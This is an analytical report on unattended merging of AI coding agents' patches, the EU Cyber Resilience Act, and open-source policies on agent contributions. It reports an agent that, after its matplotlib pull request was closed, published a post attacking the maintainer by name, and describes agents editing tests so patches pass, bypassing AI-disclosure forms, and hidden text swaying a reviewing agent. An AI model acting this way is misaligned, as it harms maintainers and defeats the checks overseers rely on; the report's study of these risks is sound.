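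Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

The most useful result for anyone who sets merge rules may be that agents often found the flaw in their own code when the researchers asked whether it had any bugs. On average, they identified the exact flaw 69.9% of the time. They rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A second AI check before merging therefore looks worthwhile, although the merge would still be unattended in the sense used here. The researchers asked only about code already known to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms such a check would raise.

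### Which models the evidence covers

Much of this evidence concerns models that companies have already replaced.

| Study | Models or agents tested | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and Suleiman; Chung and Hassan; Kraishan | Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Cursor, mostly as people used them in 2025 | Newer models have replaced those of that period |
| Mierczuk and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Both superseded |
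| Veracode | 11 models, with GPT-5.5 the best | The best model is superseded |
| Sun and colleagues, both sets of tasks | GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol superseded |
| Sun and colleagues, C and C++ tasks only | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Recent, though GPT-6 Astra already has a successor |

The results so far don't show that the newest models have solved the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was unsafe. In *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 30 October that Claude and GPT-6 led the rankings, and described progress as slow. Still, a company that uses a late-2026 model should treat the rates from 2025 as rough starting points and measure its own rates.

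### Flaws found in released software

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead starts with vulnerabilities that reached the public and works backwards. Its dashboard lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rates 43 of them critical or high. One is a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, which let attackers write files outside a temporary folder. The radar links this flaw to Claude Code, and it closely resembles the one in our example.

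The lab collects public security advisories and looks for the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed each flaw. It traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them, and checks that commit for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. The lab then uses an AI model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

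Vibe Security Radar acknowledges that this method misses a lot. It can't detect a tool that leaves no signature or cover closed-source code or flaws without a public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned had a fix. It also counts some cases it shouldn't, because the tracing can point to the wrong commit and the AI model can misjudge a borderline case.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. This doesn't show that AI code became less safe, because people may have merged more of it, or more of it may have carried a signature.

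Zhao, one of the radar's researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was 5 to 10 times higher. Based on the dashboard's count, that would be roughly 390 to 780 vulnerabilities. Zhao argued that the low count must reflect blind spots, because Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits, but the radar had linked only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities (0.15%) to AI.

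I̶t is right that the radar has blind spots, but this comparison exaggerates them.

Only about 11,200 of the advisories had a fix to trace, and 78 is 0.7% of those. Also, many vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 are in code that people wrote before coding agents existed, so there is no reason to expect AI's share of them to match its share of new commits.

The radar shows that flaws in code written with AI tools reach released software. It can't be used to calculate a flaw rate, because nobody knows the total number of AI patches from which the 78 flaws came. It also doesn't record whether anyone reviewed those patches before merging.

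### A worked estimate

An organisation can combine its four numbers by multiplying them:

expected flaws released = patches × share unreviewed × flaw rate × share missed by automated checks

Suppose a company merges 1,000 agent patches a year, half of them without human review. If 3% of patches contain a security flaw and automated checks miss half of the flawed ones, the company merges 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 7.5 flawed patches a year without review. These inputs are illustrative, and the table varies them one at a time.

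| Input | Starting value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches per year | 1,000 | 500 gives 3.75 | 2,000 gives 15 |
| Share unreviewed | 50% | 20% gives 3 | 80% gives 12 |
| Flaw rate | 3% | 1% gives 2.5 | 12% gives 30 |
| Share missed by automated checks | 50% | 30% gives 4.5 | 90% gives 13.5 |

The formula gives 0.3 flawed patches a year with all four lower values and about 173 with all four higher values. That range is too wide to be a useful prediction. The formula is more useful for comparing merge rules and for finding which input most needs measuring, which here is the flaw rate.

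A company's own history of confirmed vulnerabilities, traced back to the patches that caused them, is a better source for the flaw rate than a scanner. If the company runs the same scanner before merging, it should catch nearly all the flaws counted in the scanner-based rate. The flaws that get through are the ones the scanner can't detect, which that rate never included. Scans can still show a trend. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes running analysis tools immediately before and after each AI-written commit to separate new problems from old ones, and a company could do the same in its own repositories.

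The formula also leaves out flaws that human reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch half of the flaws that get past the automated checks. The 500 reviewed patches then add 3.75 flawed ones, for a total of 11.25. If people reviewed all 1,000 patches, the total would fall to 7.5. Mandatory review would therefore prevent 3.75 flawed patches a year and require 500 extra reviews, or about 133 for each flawed patch prevented. That is a lot of work for a volunteer maintainer, but perhaps not for a company whose product protects people's files.

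Better automated checks could achieve as much. If a second AI check reduced the share missed from 50% to 30%, the total would fall from 11.25 to 6.75 without any extra human review. The 69.9% recognition rate that Sun and colleagues measured makes such an improvement plausible, but it comes from one kind of flaw in 20 tasks. Several checks can also miss the same flaw. Passing the tests may be very weak evidence that the code is sound when a pull request changes the tests as well as the code, as some did in Soualhi and Suleiman's study.

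The storage company has to be careful about what it counts as a patch. A single library update might contain 40 patches that the foundation merged unattended. If, as before, 3% of patches have a flaw and the checks miss half of those, each patch has a 1.5% chance of introducing a flaw that the checks miss. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%, but a company that counted the update as a single patch would put the risk at 1.5%. The 45% figure treats the patches as independent, which they may not be if agents copy each other's mistakes, and it ignores anything the company's own tests would catch.

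## Setting merge rules in a company that sells software

The CRA lets the storage company choose its merge rule and doesn't require a person to read each change. But a company that merges code nobody has read has to explain why its product is still secure enough. Passing tests are a good explanation only if they cover the relevant risks.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The main duties are in Annexes I and VII and in Article 13, which Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) reproduces. None of them mentions merging, so the last column shows how they apply to merging.

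| Provision | What the manufacturer must do | What this means for a merge rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2) | Assess the product's cybersecurity risks and act on the result from planning to maintenance | Treat unattended merging as a source of risk |
| Article 13(3) and (4) | Write down the assessment, including how the product meets each applicable security requirement, and put it in the technical documentation | Explain which risks the checks before merging control |
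| Article 13(7) | Record vulnerabilities and other relevant security information, and update the assessment where necessary | Revise the assessment when a flaw gets through |
| Article 13(14) | Take account of changes in the development process of products made in series | Reassess before replacing human reviewers with an agent |
| Annex I, Part I | Ensure a level of security appropriate to the risks, and supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Block any release that contains such a vulnerability |
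| Annex I, Part II | Test and review the product's security effectively and regularly | Keep the tests up to date |
| Annex VII | Describe the development and production processes and include test reports | Keep the rule, its past versions and the results |

Article 13(14) is easy to overlook when a company switches on auto-merge for a product it already makes. The switch changes the company's development process, even if the product looks the same. The company should record when it made the switch and why it thought the remaining checks were enough.

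The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities covers only flaws that are already known and that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. When the storage company released its firmware, nobody knew about the missing file-name check, so the device probably met this requirement. It still had to meet the broader requirement of an appropriate level of security. After day 60, the company also couldn't keep selling devices with the old firmware, because the vulnerability was known by then. It is harder to say whether a company "knows" about a flaw that only its agent has noticed, and this question comes up again when the company has to report the flaw.

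The company must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the sale, or for the support period if that is longer. Bauer Group's compliance guide, *Annex VII*, lists the type of each test and the tool used alongside the results. Repository services often delete test logs long before the retention period ends, so the company needs its own copies of anything it plans to rely on.

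A company also can't decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. According to Orrick, the Commission's July 2026 guidance measures risk against the level of security the product needs, whatever the manufacturer's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. A small company can therefore choose a cheaper check that controls the risk, but the expense of reviewers doesn't justify having no effective check.

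Warnings to customers have limited value too. According to Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's commentary, a manual that says to use a product only on trusted networks doesn't make up for, for example, a control interface without a login. By the same reasoning, telling owners to open only archives they trust would not make up for a missing file-name check.

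### Whether a person has to read each change

The CRA comes closest to requiring human review in Annex I, Part II, which tells manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security, as quoted on cyberresilienceact.eu. Because the review covers the security of the *product*, and "regular" suits a periodic examination better than a check on every merge, this is a weak basis for requiring code reviews, though someone could argue that "reviews" means them. The EU's legislators did require an alternative to automation in Article 13(17), under which a manufacturer may not limit users to automated tools when they want to contact it, but they included no similar sentence about code.

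Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, mechanically repeating the same tests is not enough, and products with higher risks need more frequent testing. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a new section in the final version of the guidance that requires manufacturers to regularly consider whether new threats or newly discovered vulnerabilities call for changes to their tests. Neither firm reports a requirement for human code review. But a company that merges whatever passes its tests relies on them as its main safeguard, so it would struggle to defend leaving them unchanged for two years.

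Manufacturers may eventually get more detailed instructions from European standards. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. At the time of the July guidance, the EU had not cited any standard for the CRA, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

The most relevant draft is *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) from CEN, a European standards body. Its principles include secure coding practices that avoid or detect common weaknesses, for example by using tools that find programming errors. They don't require a person to read the code, and CEN says the activities in the draft suit different development methods. The detailed clauses on secure implementation and verification are worth checking in the final text. CEN also lets the manufacturer set its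 own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as it considers the state of the art, applicable standards and how people will use the product. This fits the Commission's guidance only if those considerations actually limit what the manufacturer can accept.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a US federal guide to secure development, distinguishes code review, done by a person, from code analysis, done by tools. Under practice PW.7, an organisation decides whether to use one or both, then records and deals with the problems it finds. PW.8 covers testing the software as it runs. PS.1 covers protecting code from unauthorised changes, and one of its examples is having a code owner approve every change made by someone else. The examples are optional. A company can therefore follow the SSDF without having a person read each patch, but it has to make that choice deliberately.

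NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or SP 800-218A, adds practices for organisations that develop AI models or build them into other software, so it is more relevant to the supplier of a coding agent than to a company that uses one. It treats human-written and AI-generated source code alike because it assumes that an organisation should evaluate all code before using it, but it doesn't require a human to do the evaluation.

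| Document | Subject | Version and status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 40000-1-2 | CRA principles and risk management | Draft; out for comment in October 2025, with publication planned for 28 February 2027 |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | CRA vulnerability handling | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| EN IEC 62443-4-1, amended | Secure development of industrial products | Draft; out for comment in March 2026, with publication planned for 23 August 2027 |
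| SP 800-218 (SSDF) | Secure development in general | Version 1.1, from February 2022; NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Final version published in July 2024 |

CRA Guide's *Risk assessment* gives 30 August 2026 as the target for the standard on risk, but the date now planned is about six months later. If CEN meets the new date, manufacturers will have less than ten months with the finished text before the CRA applies in full.

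### Whether AI-written code can comply at all

Ludvigsen (2025) takes a much stricter view in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, judging language models against five norms of security engineering: don't rely on secrecy, follow best practice, follow the state of the art, understand every component, and be available when needed. Ludvigsen concludes that the models fail these norms because they give wrong answers and outsiders can't fully inspect how they work. Annex I of the CRA reflects the same norms and requires precision, which the models lack. On this view, a company that uses them to develop security systems goes against both the law and good practice.

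Ludvigsen cites three studies of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023 to argue that language models suit only very simple programming. Those studies are clearly out of date for agents that can complete long software tasks. But newer benchmarks still find plenty of insecure code, so the concern about reliability does not depend on the older studies.

The legal step is weaker, because Annex I sets requirements for the product and for how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. If a patch keeps every archive inside the right folder, the product is no less secure because the model might have written a worse patch on another day. Ludvigsen's point that even 99% accuracy is too low concerns systems that answer thousands of queries a second. It is a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a firewall, but a merged patch is ordinary code that runs without the model.

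The objection about secrecy has a similar problem. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. Code from an opaque model can satisfy this principle if the code itself is open to inspection.

The norm of understanding every component is harder to dismiss. After an unattended merge, the company may have nobody who can explain how the new code works or why it is safe. Article 13(3) requires the company to document how it implements the security requirements, which it can't do properly for code it doesn't understand. Ludvigsen also accepts extra systems around the model as a solution. A merge rule with good checks is one such system, so the paper supports strict merge rules better than a ban.

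Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, attacks the CRA from the other side. The problem there is AI agents that find and exploit flaws in other people's products, whoever wrote the code. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the CRA depends on four assumptions:

1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
3. Exploitation is rare enough to stand out.
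4. Manufacturers can repair flaws about as fast as others find them.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that the CRA can cope if the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can prioritise the most serious flaws, but not if the other three fail. A product can pass every check and, without changing, become easy to attack a week later because an agent has found an old flaw in it.

In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, along with 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, at roughly $152 per task. Mayoral-Vilches also cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerability-exploit pairs, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The analysis covers only vulnerabilities for which an exploit exists, so a manufacturer can't use it to estimate how likely an average flaw is to be exploited.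 It does suggest that a company will have little time to respond when somebody exploits one.

But saying that the CRA "breaks" is an exaggeration, because the manufacturer's duties continue after the assessment before sale. The manufacturer must update the risk assessment during the support period, handle vulnerabilities, and correct or withdraw a product that it has reason to believe doesn't comply. Mayoral-Vilches also complains that the CRA has no variable for what attackers can do. The July guidance partly addresses this by making manufacturers consider whether new threats call for new tests. The stronger part of the argument concerns companies whose patches always arrive too late, and the guidance won't help them.

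The proposed remedy is continuous defence by AI agents. In tests on two robots, it cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The tests evaluated a defensive product from Alias Robotics, where Mayoral-Vilches works. They covered attacks on running machines, so they are of little help in deciding which patches to merge. The competition results matter more for that decision, because if an attacker can search a release for flaws at such a low price, the manufacturer can do the same before releasing it. An authority might reasonably ask a manufacturer that skipped this search to explain why.

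### Four merge rules compared

A manufacturer can have humans review every change, have them review only changes to security-sensitive files, have a second agent review changes, or rely on automated tests. Take the 1,000 agent patches from the earlier estimate, of which 30 contain a security flaw, and suppose that the automated checks stop 15 of those. The comparison below also assumes that:

- a human review takes 20 minutes and catches half of the remaining flaws;
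- a fifth of patches touch security-sensitive files, and these contain 60% of the remaining flaws;
- the second agent catches 40% of the remaining flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound patches, and a person spends 20 minutes on each alarm.

| Merge rule | Flawed patches merged per year | Human time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 15 | None |
| Human review of security-sensitive files | 10.5 | 67 hours |
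| Review by a second agent | 9 | 18 hours |
| Human review of everything | 7.5 | 333 hours |
| Second agent, plus human review of security-sensitive files | 6.3 | Up to 85 hours |

These inputs are invented, so a company should replace them with its own. With these numbers, the combined rule lets through fewer flawed patches than human review of everything and takes about a quarter of the time. This result depends on the agent and the humans missing different flaws. If the humans catch only flaws that the agent has already caught, the combined rule lets through 9 flawed patches, no better than the agent alone.

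**Human review of everything** works best when there are few patches and the reviewers know the code. Reviewers tend to miss removed checks and flaws that depend on code outside the patch. As agents submit more patches, reviewers get tired and start to approve them by habit. The repository's history can show this, for example through a 900-line change approved in 40 seconds or a reviewer who hasn't asked for a correction in three months. The rule records who approved each patch and when, which identifies who was responsible but doesn't prove that they read it.

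**Human review of security-sensitive files** depends on a list of files, such as those that handle passwords, encryption or data from untrusted sources. The list goes out of date as the software changes. For example, an agent may move the code that checks file names into a new, unlisted file, and later changes to that code will then merge without human review. Unless the company regularly compares the list with the repository, it may discover the omission only when it traces a vulnerability to that file. Still, the list is good evidence that somebody thought about where the risks are, especially if each entry has a reason and a date.

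**Review by a second agent** costs little enough to apply to every patch, and the agent doesn't get bored. It may miss the same flaws as the first agent, particularly if both use the same model. Text hidden in a patch may also persuade the reviewing agent to approve it. The agent's instructions matter a great deal, since the agents that Sun and colleagues tested often recognised a flaw when asked about bugs but rarely raised it themselves. A high approval rate may mean that the code is good or that the review is useless. The agent's reports can be better evidence than a human's click, provided that the company keeps the model's version, the instructions and the findings. They can also count against the company if the agent described the flaw and the patch was merged anyway.

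**Tests only** is the cheapest rule, and it catches a known mistake every time if there is a test for it. It misses mistakes that nobody thought to test for. It also fails if the agent that writes the patch can edit the tests to make them pass. These failures are hard to see from inside the company because every merged patch has passed its tests, and the first sign may be a message from a researcher or an attack on a customer. The logs record exactly which tests ran, so they can also be used to show which tests didn't exist.

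A company can test any of these rules before something goes wrong. It can put known flaws into patches in a private copy of the repository, submit them without warning the reviewers, and count how many get through. Twenty planted flaws won't give a precise rate, but a rule that lets 15 of them through needs work. The results would also help show that the company tests its process.

Whatever merge rules a company chooses, an agent that writes patches shouldn't be able to change them. A person should approve changes to the tests, the merge settings and the list of sensitive files. Otherwise, the agent could weaken a check in the same pull request the check is supposed to apply to.

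### When a patch makes the product legally new

If a merged patch substantially modifies a product that the company has already sold, the modified product counts as new under the CRA, and the company must assess its conformity again before supplying it. The company can reuse the old tests and documents for the parts that haven't changed.

The size of the patch doesn't decide this. In its March 2026 draft, the European Commission asks whether an update changes the product's intended purpose, or creates new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't cover. Relevant signs include a new interface or outside dependency, a new kind of attack, and a change that makes a known attack easier or more harmful. The draft's examples show how this works:

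| Update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dashboard that displays data from machines can now control them | Yes | Its purpose has changed |
| A messaging app gains group chats that the original assessment covered | No | The manufacturer had already assessed the risks |
| An app gains a "remember me" login that stores access tokens on the device | Yes | Attackers could steal the tokens, a risk the assessment left out |
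| A security update corrects a check on input that could cause a memory error | No | It only reduces risk |
| A security update moves file encryption from the user's device to a remote service | Yes | The product now does something different |

According to SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, the final guidance keeps the dashboard example and the exception for features that the manufacturer planned and assessed from the start. Recital 39 of the CRA, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 39*, gives an example close to the storage company's business: a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check what users enter. If an agent added support for another archive format, the company would need to check whether its risk assessment covered that format, even if the new feature was delivered with a security fix.

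In the Commission's draft, a security update could be a substantial modification if it introduced risks that the manufacturer had not foreseen. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final version instead refers to "new or increased" risks, and gives the examples of an update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach. This change matters for agents' security fixes, which sometimes repair one flaw but weaken another safeguard.

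The other change concerns products sold before 11 December 2027. Under the draft, a manufacturer that substantially modified one of these had to comply with the CRA "in its entirety". According to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the final version requires only the modified part to comply. The draft also says that manufacturers of older products should be able to show, if an authority asks, that their updates were not substantial modifications. A company that merges updates automatically therefore needs a record of how it decided whether each update was a substantial modification.

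The guidance is less helpful about a patch that creates a vulnerability by accident. Suppose the storage company had also sent its new firmware to devices it had already sold. The update removed an existing safeguard and made attacks easier, which is one of the Commission's signs of a substantial modification. Under a literal reading of the test, every update that introduces a serious bug could create a new product, usually long before anyone noticed the bug.

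The Commission can't intend that, since a new conformity assessment would do nothing for owners who need a repair. None of the draft's 11 examples of software updates concerns a mistake in a routine update. It makes more sense to treat the mistake as a vulnerability, which the company must fix without delay, and to apply the substantial-modification test only to what the update was designed to do. An authority could still disagree, particularly if the risk assessment didn't cover hostile archives.

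Schutzwerk recommends a short security review of the changes before each release. The questions are which interfaces, data flows, permissions and dependencies are different, what new abuse this allows, and whether the risk assessment is still accurate. An agent could draft the answers, but a person should decide any case where an answer suggests a new risk. Keeping security fixes separate from new features also helps, and Annex I requires this for security updates where technically feasible.

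### The storage company's unattended update

Requiring human review of every change probably would not have kept the flaw in the storage company's library update from reaching customers. Nobody reviewed the update, but a reviewer would probably have seen only a pull request that changed one version number, and approving it would have satisfied the rule. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to open the library's own changes and notice that a check was missing. How far a company must examine the components it takes in is a separate duty, discussed later.

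The missing test is harder to excuse. Programmers have known about this attack for years, and the company sold a device that opens archives from strangers, so its risk assessment should have included the attack. A test would need only one small archive containing a file named "../test", and would fail if the file appeared outside the chosen folder. This test would have stopped the update in seconds, even under the cheapest of the four rules.

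For a product that holds people's files, the combined rule is a sensible choice. The second agent should read the changes inside the library as well as the company's own pull request, with instructions to look for safeguards that have disappeared. A person should read the agent's report before approving updates to any component that handles files from strangers. The company therefore needs to include the file that lists library versions among its security-sensitive files, or these updates will again merge without human approval.

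Schutzwerk suggests a register that connects each risk to the measures against it. For this risk, the company's entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A crafted archive writes files outside the chosen folder |
| Function affected | Unpacking, through the foundation's library |
| Expected use | Owners open archives from people they don't know |
| Measures | Hostile archives in the tests; review by a second agent; human approval of library updates; no permission for the unpacking program to change system files |
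| Evidence | Test results, the agent's report and the approver's name for each release |
| Remaining risk | An unfamiliar attack could still overwrite the owner's files, but not the programs that run the device |
| Information for owners | How to install security updates and report a problem |

The limit on permissions may be the most valuable measure in the table, even though it has nothing to do with merging. With it, the same flaw could still have destroyed some owners' files, but a crafted archive could not have replaced the device's own programs. The company can therefore accept a somewhat less strict merge rule if its product limits the damage a bad patch can do.

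## Setting contribution rules in an open-source project

The archive test that would have stopped the flaw at the storage company would have been more useful at the foundation, where it could have stopped the patch on day 0 for every company that uses the library. But the CRA requires much less of a steward than of a manufacturer, and nothing of a volunteer who gives software away. Open-source projects therefore write most of their rules about agents' patches themselves.

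### What the CRA asks of a steward

Article 24, which Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces, requires a steward to:

- have a cybersecurity policy, documented "in a verifiable manner", that fosters secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities;
- encourage developers, through that policy, to report vulnerabilities voluntarily and share what they learn with the open-source community;
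- cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the CRA, and give them the policy if they make a reasoned request;
- report some exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, depending on its part in the development.

"Foster" is a mild word, probably because a foundation can't give orders to volunteers. The policy may also reflect the steward's nature and its legal and organisational arrangements, so a foundation with two part-time employees can keep it short. The European Commission calls the whole regime "light-touch", but an authority that finds a steward in breach of Article 24 must require it to correct the breach.

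The Open Source Security Foundation's *Stewards Playbook* interprets these duties narrowly. It reduces the policy to a security.md file (a standard text file in the repository) and a process for reporting vulnerabilities. It also argues that authorities may not ask a steward for SBOMs, product risk assessments or evidence of a secure development process.

That argument is convincing for SBOMs and risk assessments, which the CRA requires only from manufacturers, but less so for development. Article 24 mentions secure development before vulnerabilities, and a file that gives only a contact address does little to foster secure development. An authority verifying the policy could reasonably ask how code gets into the library.

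Article 24 doesn't mention AI or merging. But if agents write many of a library's patches and a bot merges whatever passes the tests, a policy that leaves this out barely reflects how the project works. To be credible, the foundation's policy should state which changes can merge without a person reading them, which tests those changes must pass, and who can alter either rule. It should also say who is responsible for an agent's patch and how the foundation undoes a bad merge.

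The foundation should promise only what it can do. If its policy says two maintainers review every patch, but the log contains 400 unattended merges, an authority can compare the two and see that the policy wasn't followed. OpenSSF also advises choosing a contact person for the authorities and keeping an up-to-date description of the steward's role in each project.

### What a sign-off certifies

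Many projects require contributors to sign off their patches by adding a line with "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. Contributors who add this line certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that Linux kernel developers introduced in 2004.

By signing off, a contributor certifies that one of these is true:

- they wrote the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
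- they based it on earlier work, and that work's licence lets them submit it;
- someone who certified the same thing gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off. None of this concerns security, so a developer can truthfully sign off a patch that removes a safety check.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* sets extra requirements for people who submit AI-generated code. They must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for it. AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

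A certification is useful only if the project can hold someone to it. An agent can't own copyright and, as Manita and Amari point out, has no legal standing to give a warranty and no insurable liability. It can still type the sign-off line, and Git, the standard version-control program, has an option that adds the line automatically. A sign-off is therefore weak evidence that a person read the patch, but it identifies someone the project can ask about it.

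Some projects instead use a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract about the rights in contributed code. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents*, csm10495 describes a pull request to CPython, the main version of Python, that stalled because its commits carried the names of both csm10495 and GitHub Copilot, and Copilot couldn't sign the CLA. csm10495 considered redoing the commits under one name, which felt "odd". That would probably have satisfied the check, but it would also have removed the record that an AI had helped.

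### How six projects treat agents' contributions

This comparison of the rules starts from Manita and Amari's study, which covers six organisations' policies up to 7 May 2026. The six are LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers), matplotlib, SymPy, OpenInfra (the foundation behind the cloud software OpenStack), the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation's guidance is mostly about licensing, so the table uses the Linux kernel's own rules instead, which are more useful here. The entries for SymPy, OpenInfra and Apache are based on the study, and the others are based on the projects' own texts.

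| Project | Disclosure of AI use | Who is accountable | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Required for substantial AI content | The contributor, as author | Contributors read everything before submitting; agents may not act without human approval | Maintainers ask for changes; moderators can lock the discussion |
| matplotlib | The pull request form asks for it | The contributor | Contributors must fully understand and verify AI output; no bots or agents | Maintainers reject low-value patches and may ban users or report them to GitHub |
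| SymPy | Required | The contributor, with no rule for agents | Contributors must understand the code and be able to explain it | Community norms |
| OpenInfra | Required, with separate labels for generated and assisted work | The contributor, with no ban on agents | Contributors must understand the code; reviewers give it extra scrutiny | Community norms |
| Apache | Recommended | The contributor, under the CLA | No AI-specific requirement | Community norms |
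| Linux kernel | Versions of the rules differ | The person who signs off | The submitter reviews all AI code; an assistant must never send a bug report or fix itself | Maintainers can refuse a detailed review |

The Linux kernel's disclosure rule needs checking before anyone relies on it, because one version of the kernel document calls for an "Assisted-by" tag and another has no section on it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a 2025 meeting of maintainers. Sasha Levin, who pushed for them, promised to write something down but didn't commit to enforcing it. Individual maintainers may still reject a series of patches without detailed review if the contributor ignores the guidelines, according to the text around a July 2026 patch, *link AI coding assistants and tool-generated content pages*.

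Manita and Amari also scored each policy out of 30. LLVM got 20, matplotlib and OpenInfra 18 each, SymPy 12 and Apache 10. These totals aren't much help in judging security, because licensing counts for as much as human oversight. Without the licensing points, OpenInfra drops to 14 and matplotlib only to 17. Manita and Amari also based part of LLVM's score on a rule that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI, but LLVM doesn't seem to have this rule. It only expects contributors to "be able to answer questions about their work during review", although it discourages passing maintainers' feedback to a language model.

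Apache's light rules let its projects set stricter ones. In February 2026, Golin (2026) called a vote on whether NuttX, an Apache operating system for small devices, should adopt matplotlib's policy. Another participant, Laczen, objected that having an agent create and submit a pull request was "a next natural step", and wanted to punish only low-value submissions. Golin replied that a pull request with no human in the loop is slop. Laczen's proposal would let in good patches that matplotlib's policy keeps out, but somebody would have to read each patch to tell whether it's good.

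The *AI Policy* of BeeWare, which makes tools for writing apps in Python, is a compromise between the two. It lets people use agents to open pull requests but holds them responsible for whatever their agents post. Agents may not converse with reviewers. LLVM has made one exception to its ban, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain a particular set of build files.

Disclosure rules depend on contributors' honesty, and early experience isn't encouraging. In j-bowhay's thread *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, a SymPy developer described a contributor who claimed to have written all the code and tests in a pull request by hand. The tests were clearly AI-generated, and when the developer pointed this out, the contributor deleted their GitHub account.

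Agents can also bypass the form that asks about AI. Aaron Meurer, another SymPy developer, suspected in *PR descriptions being deleted* (2026) that nearly all pull requests missing the form were opened outside the website, mostly with an agent. A project that has extra checks only for patches labelled as AI work will therefore miss many of the patches it's worried about.

The six policies in the study govern who may submit a patch and what they must know about it, and rely on a maintainer to decide whether to merge it. The study's most important finding for automatic merging is that none of these policies provides for assessing risk during review, at the merge or afterwards.

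### The agent that matplotlib and SymPy turned away

The crabby-rathbun case from February 2026 shows how much a policy's wording matters. The agent's pull request to matplotlib proposed a small performance improvement. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that it addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks that help newcomers learn. Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February.

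There were two grounds for closing the pull request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the issue was open only to human contributors. Manita and Amari cite matplotlib's general ban on autonomous agents, but they quote wording that seems newer. The text that Golin copied 12 days after the closure made it "strictly forbidden" to post AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents. The current version, in Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, is broader, covering any direct interaction between outside AI tools and the project, but either version would have covered the patch.

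The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of insecurity and gatekeeping. Longterm Wiki reports that the person running the agent did not request or review the post and left the agent running for six more days.

SymPy had adopted its first AI policy only weeks earlier, after a long discussion of low-quality patches. The policy required contributors to understand and defend their code. When the same agent opened a pull request there, people recognised the account and flagged it, but they could not cite a rule about agents because the project had none.

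The agent carried on, and its log for 12 February, *Morning Later* by Rathbun (2026), lists open pull requests in seven projects. At SymPy, the agent had added release notes and asked for a preferred name and email address for the project's list of contributors. Although SymPy had a procedure for crediting authors, it had none for checking whether a contribution had a human author.

SymPy's policy can fairly be read as applying here, because whoever ran the agent was the contributor and had plainly not met the requirements. SymPy did reject the patch. But under this reading, the rule depends on an unknown person's understanding of the code. matplotlib's rule concerned how the patch was submitted, so Shambaugh could apply it without finding out who was behind the account.

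Manita, one of the study's authors, proposed restricting agents in SymPy's policy and adding a checkbox to confirm human verification. SymPy closed the proposal without merging it on 9 March, and the related issue was still open on 7 May. The missing rule could be as short as the one in SciPy's *AI Policy*, which is largely based on SymPy's. SciPy's two sentences on agents bar them from submitting pull requests autonomously and require a human to check the code and submit it.

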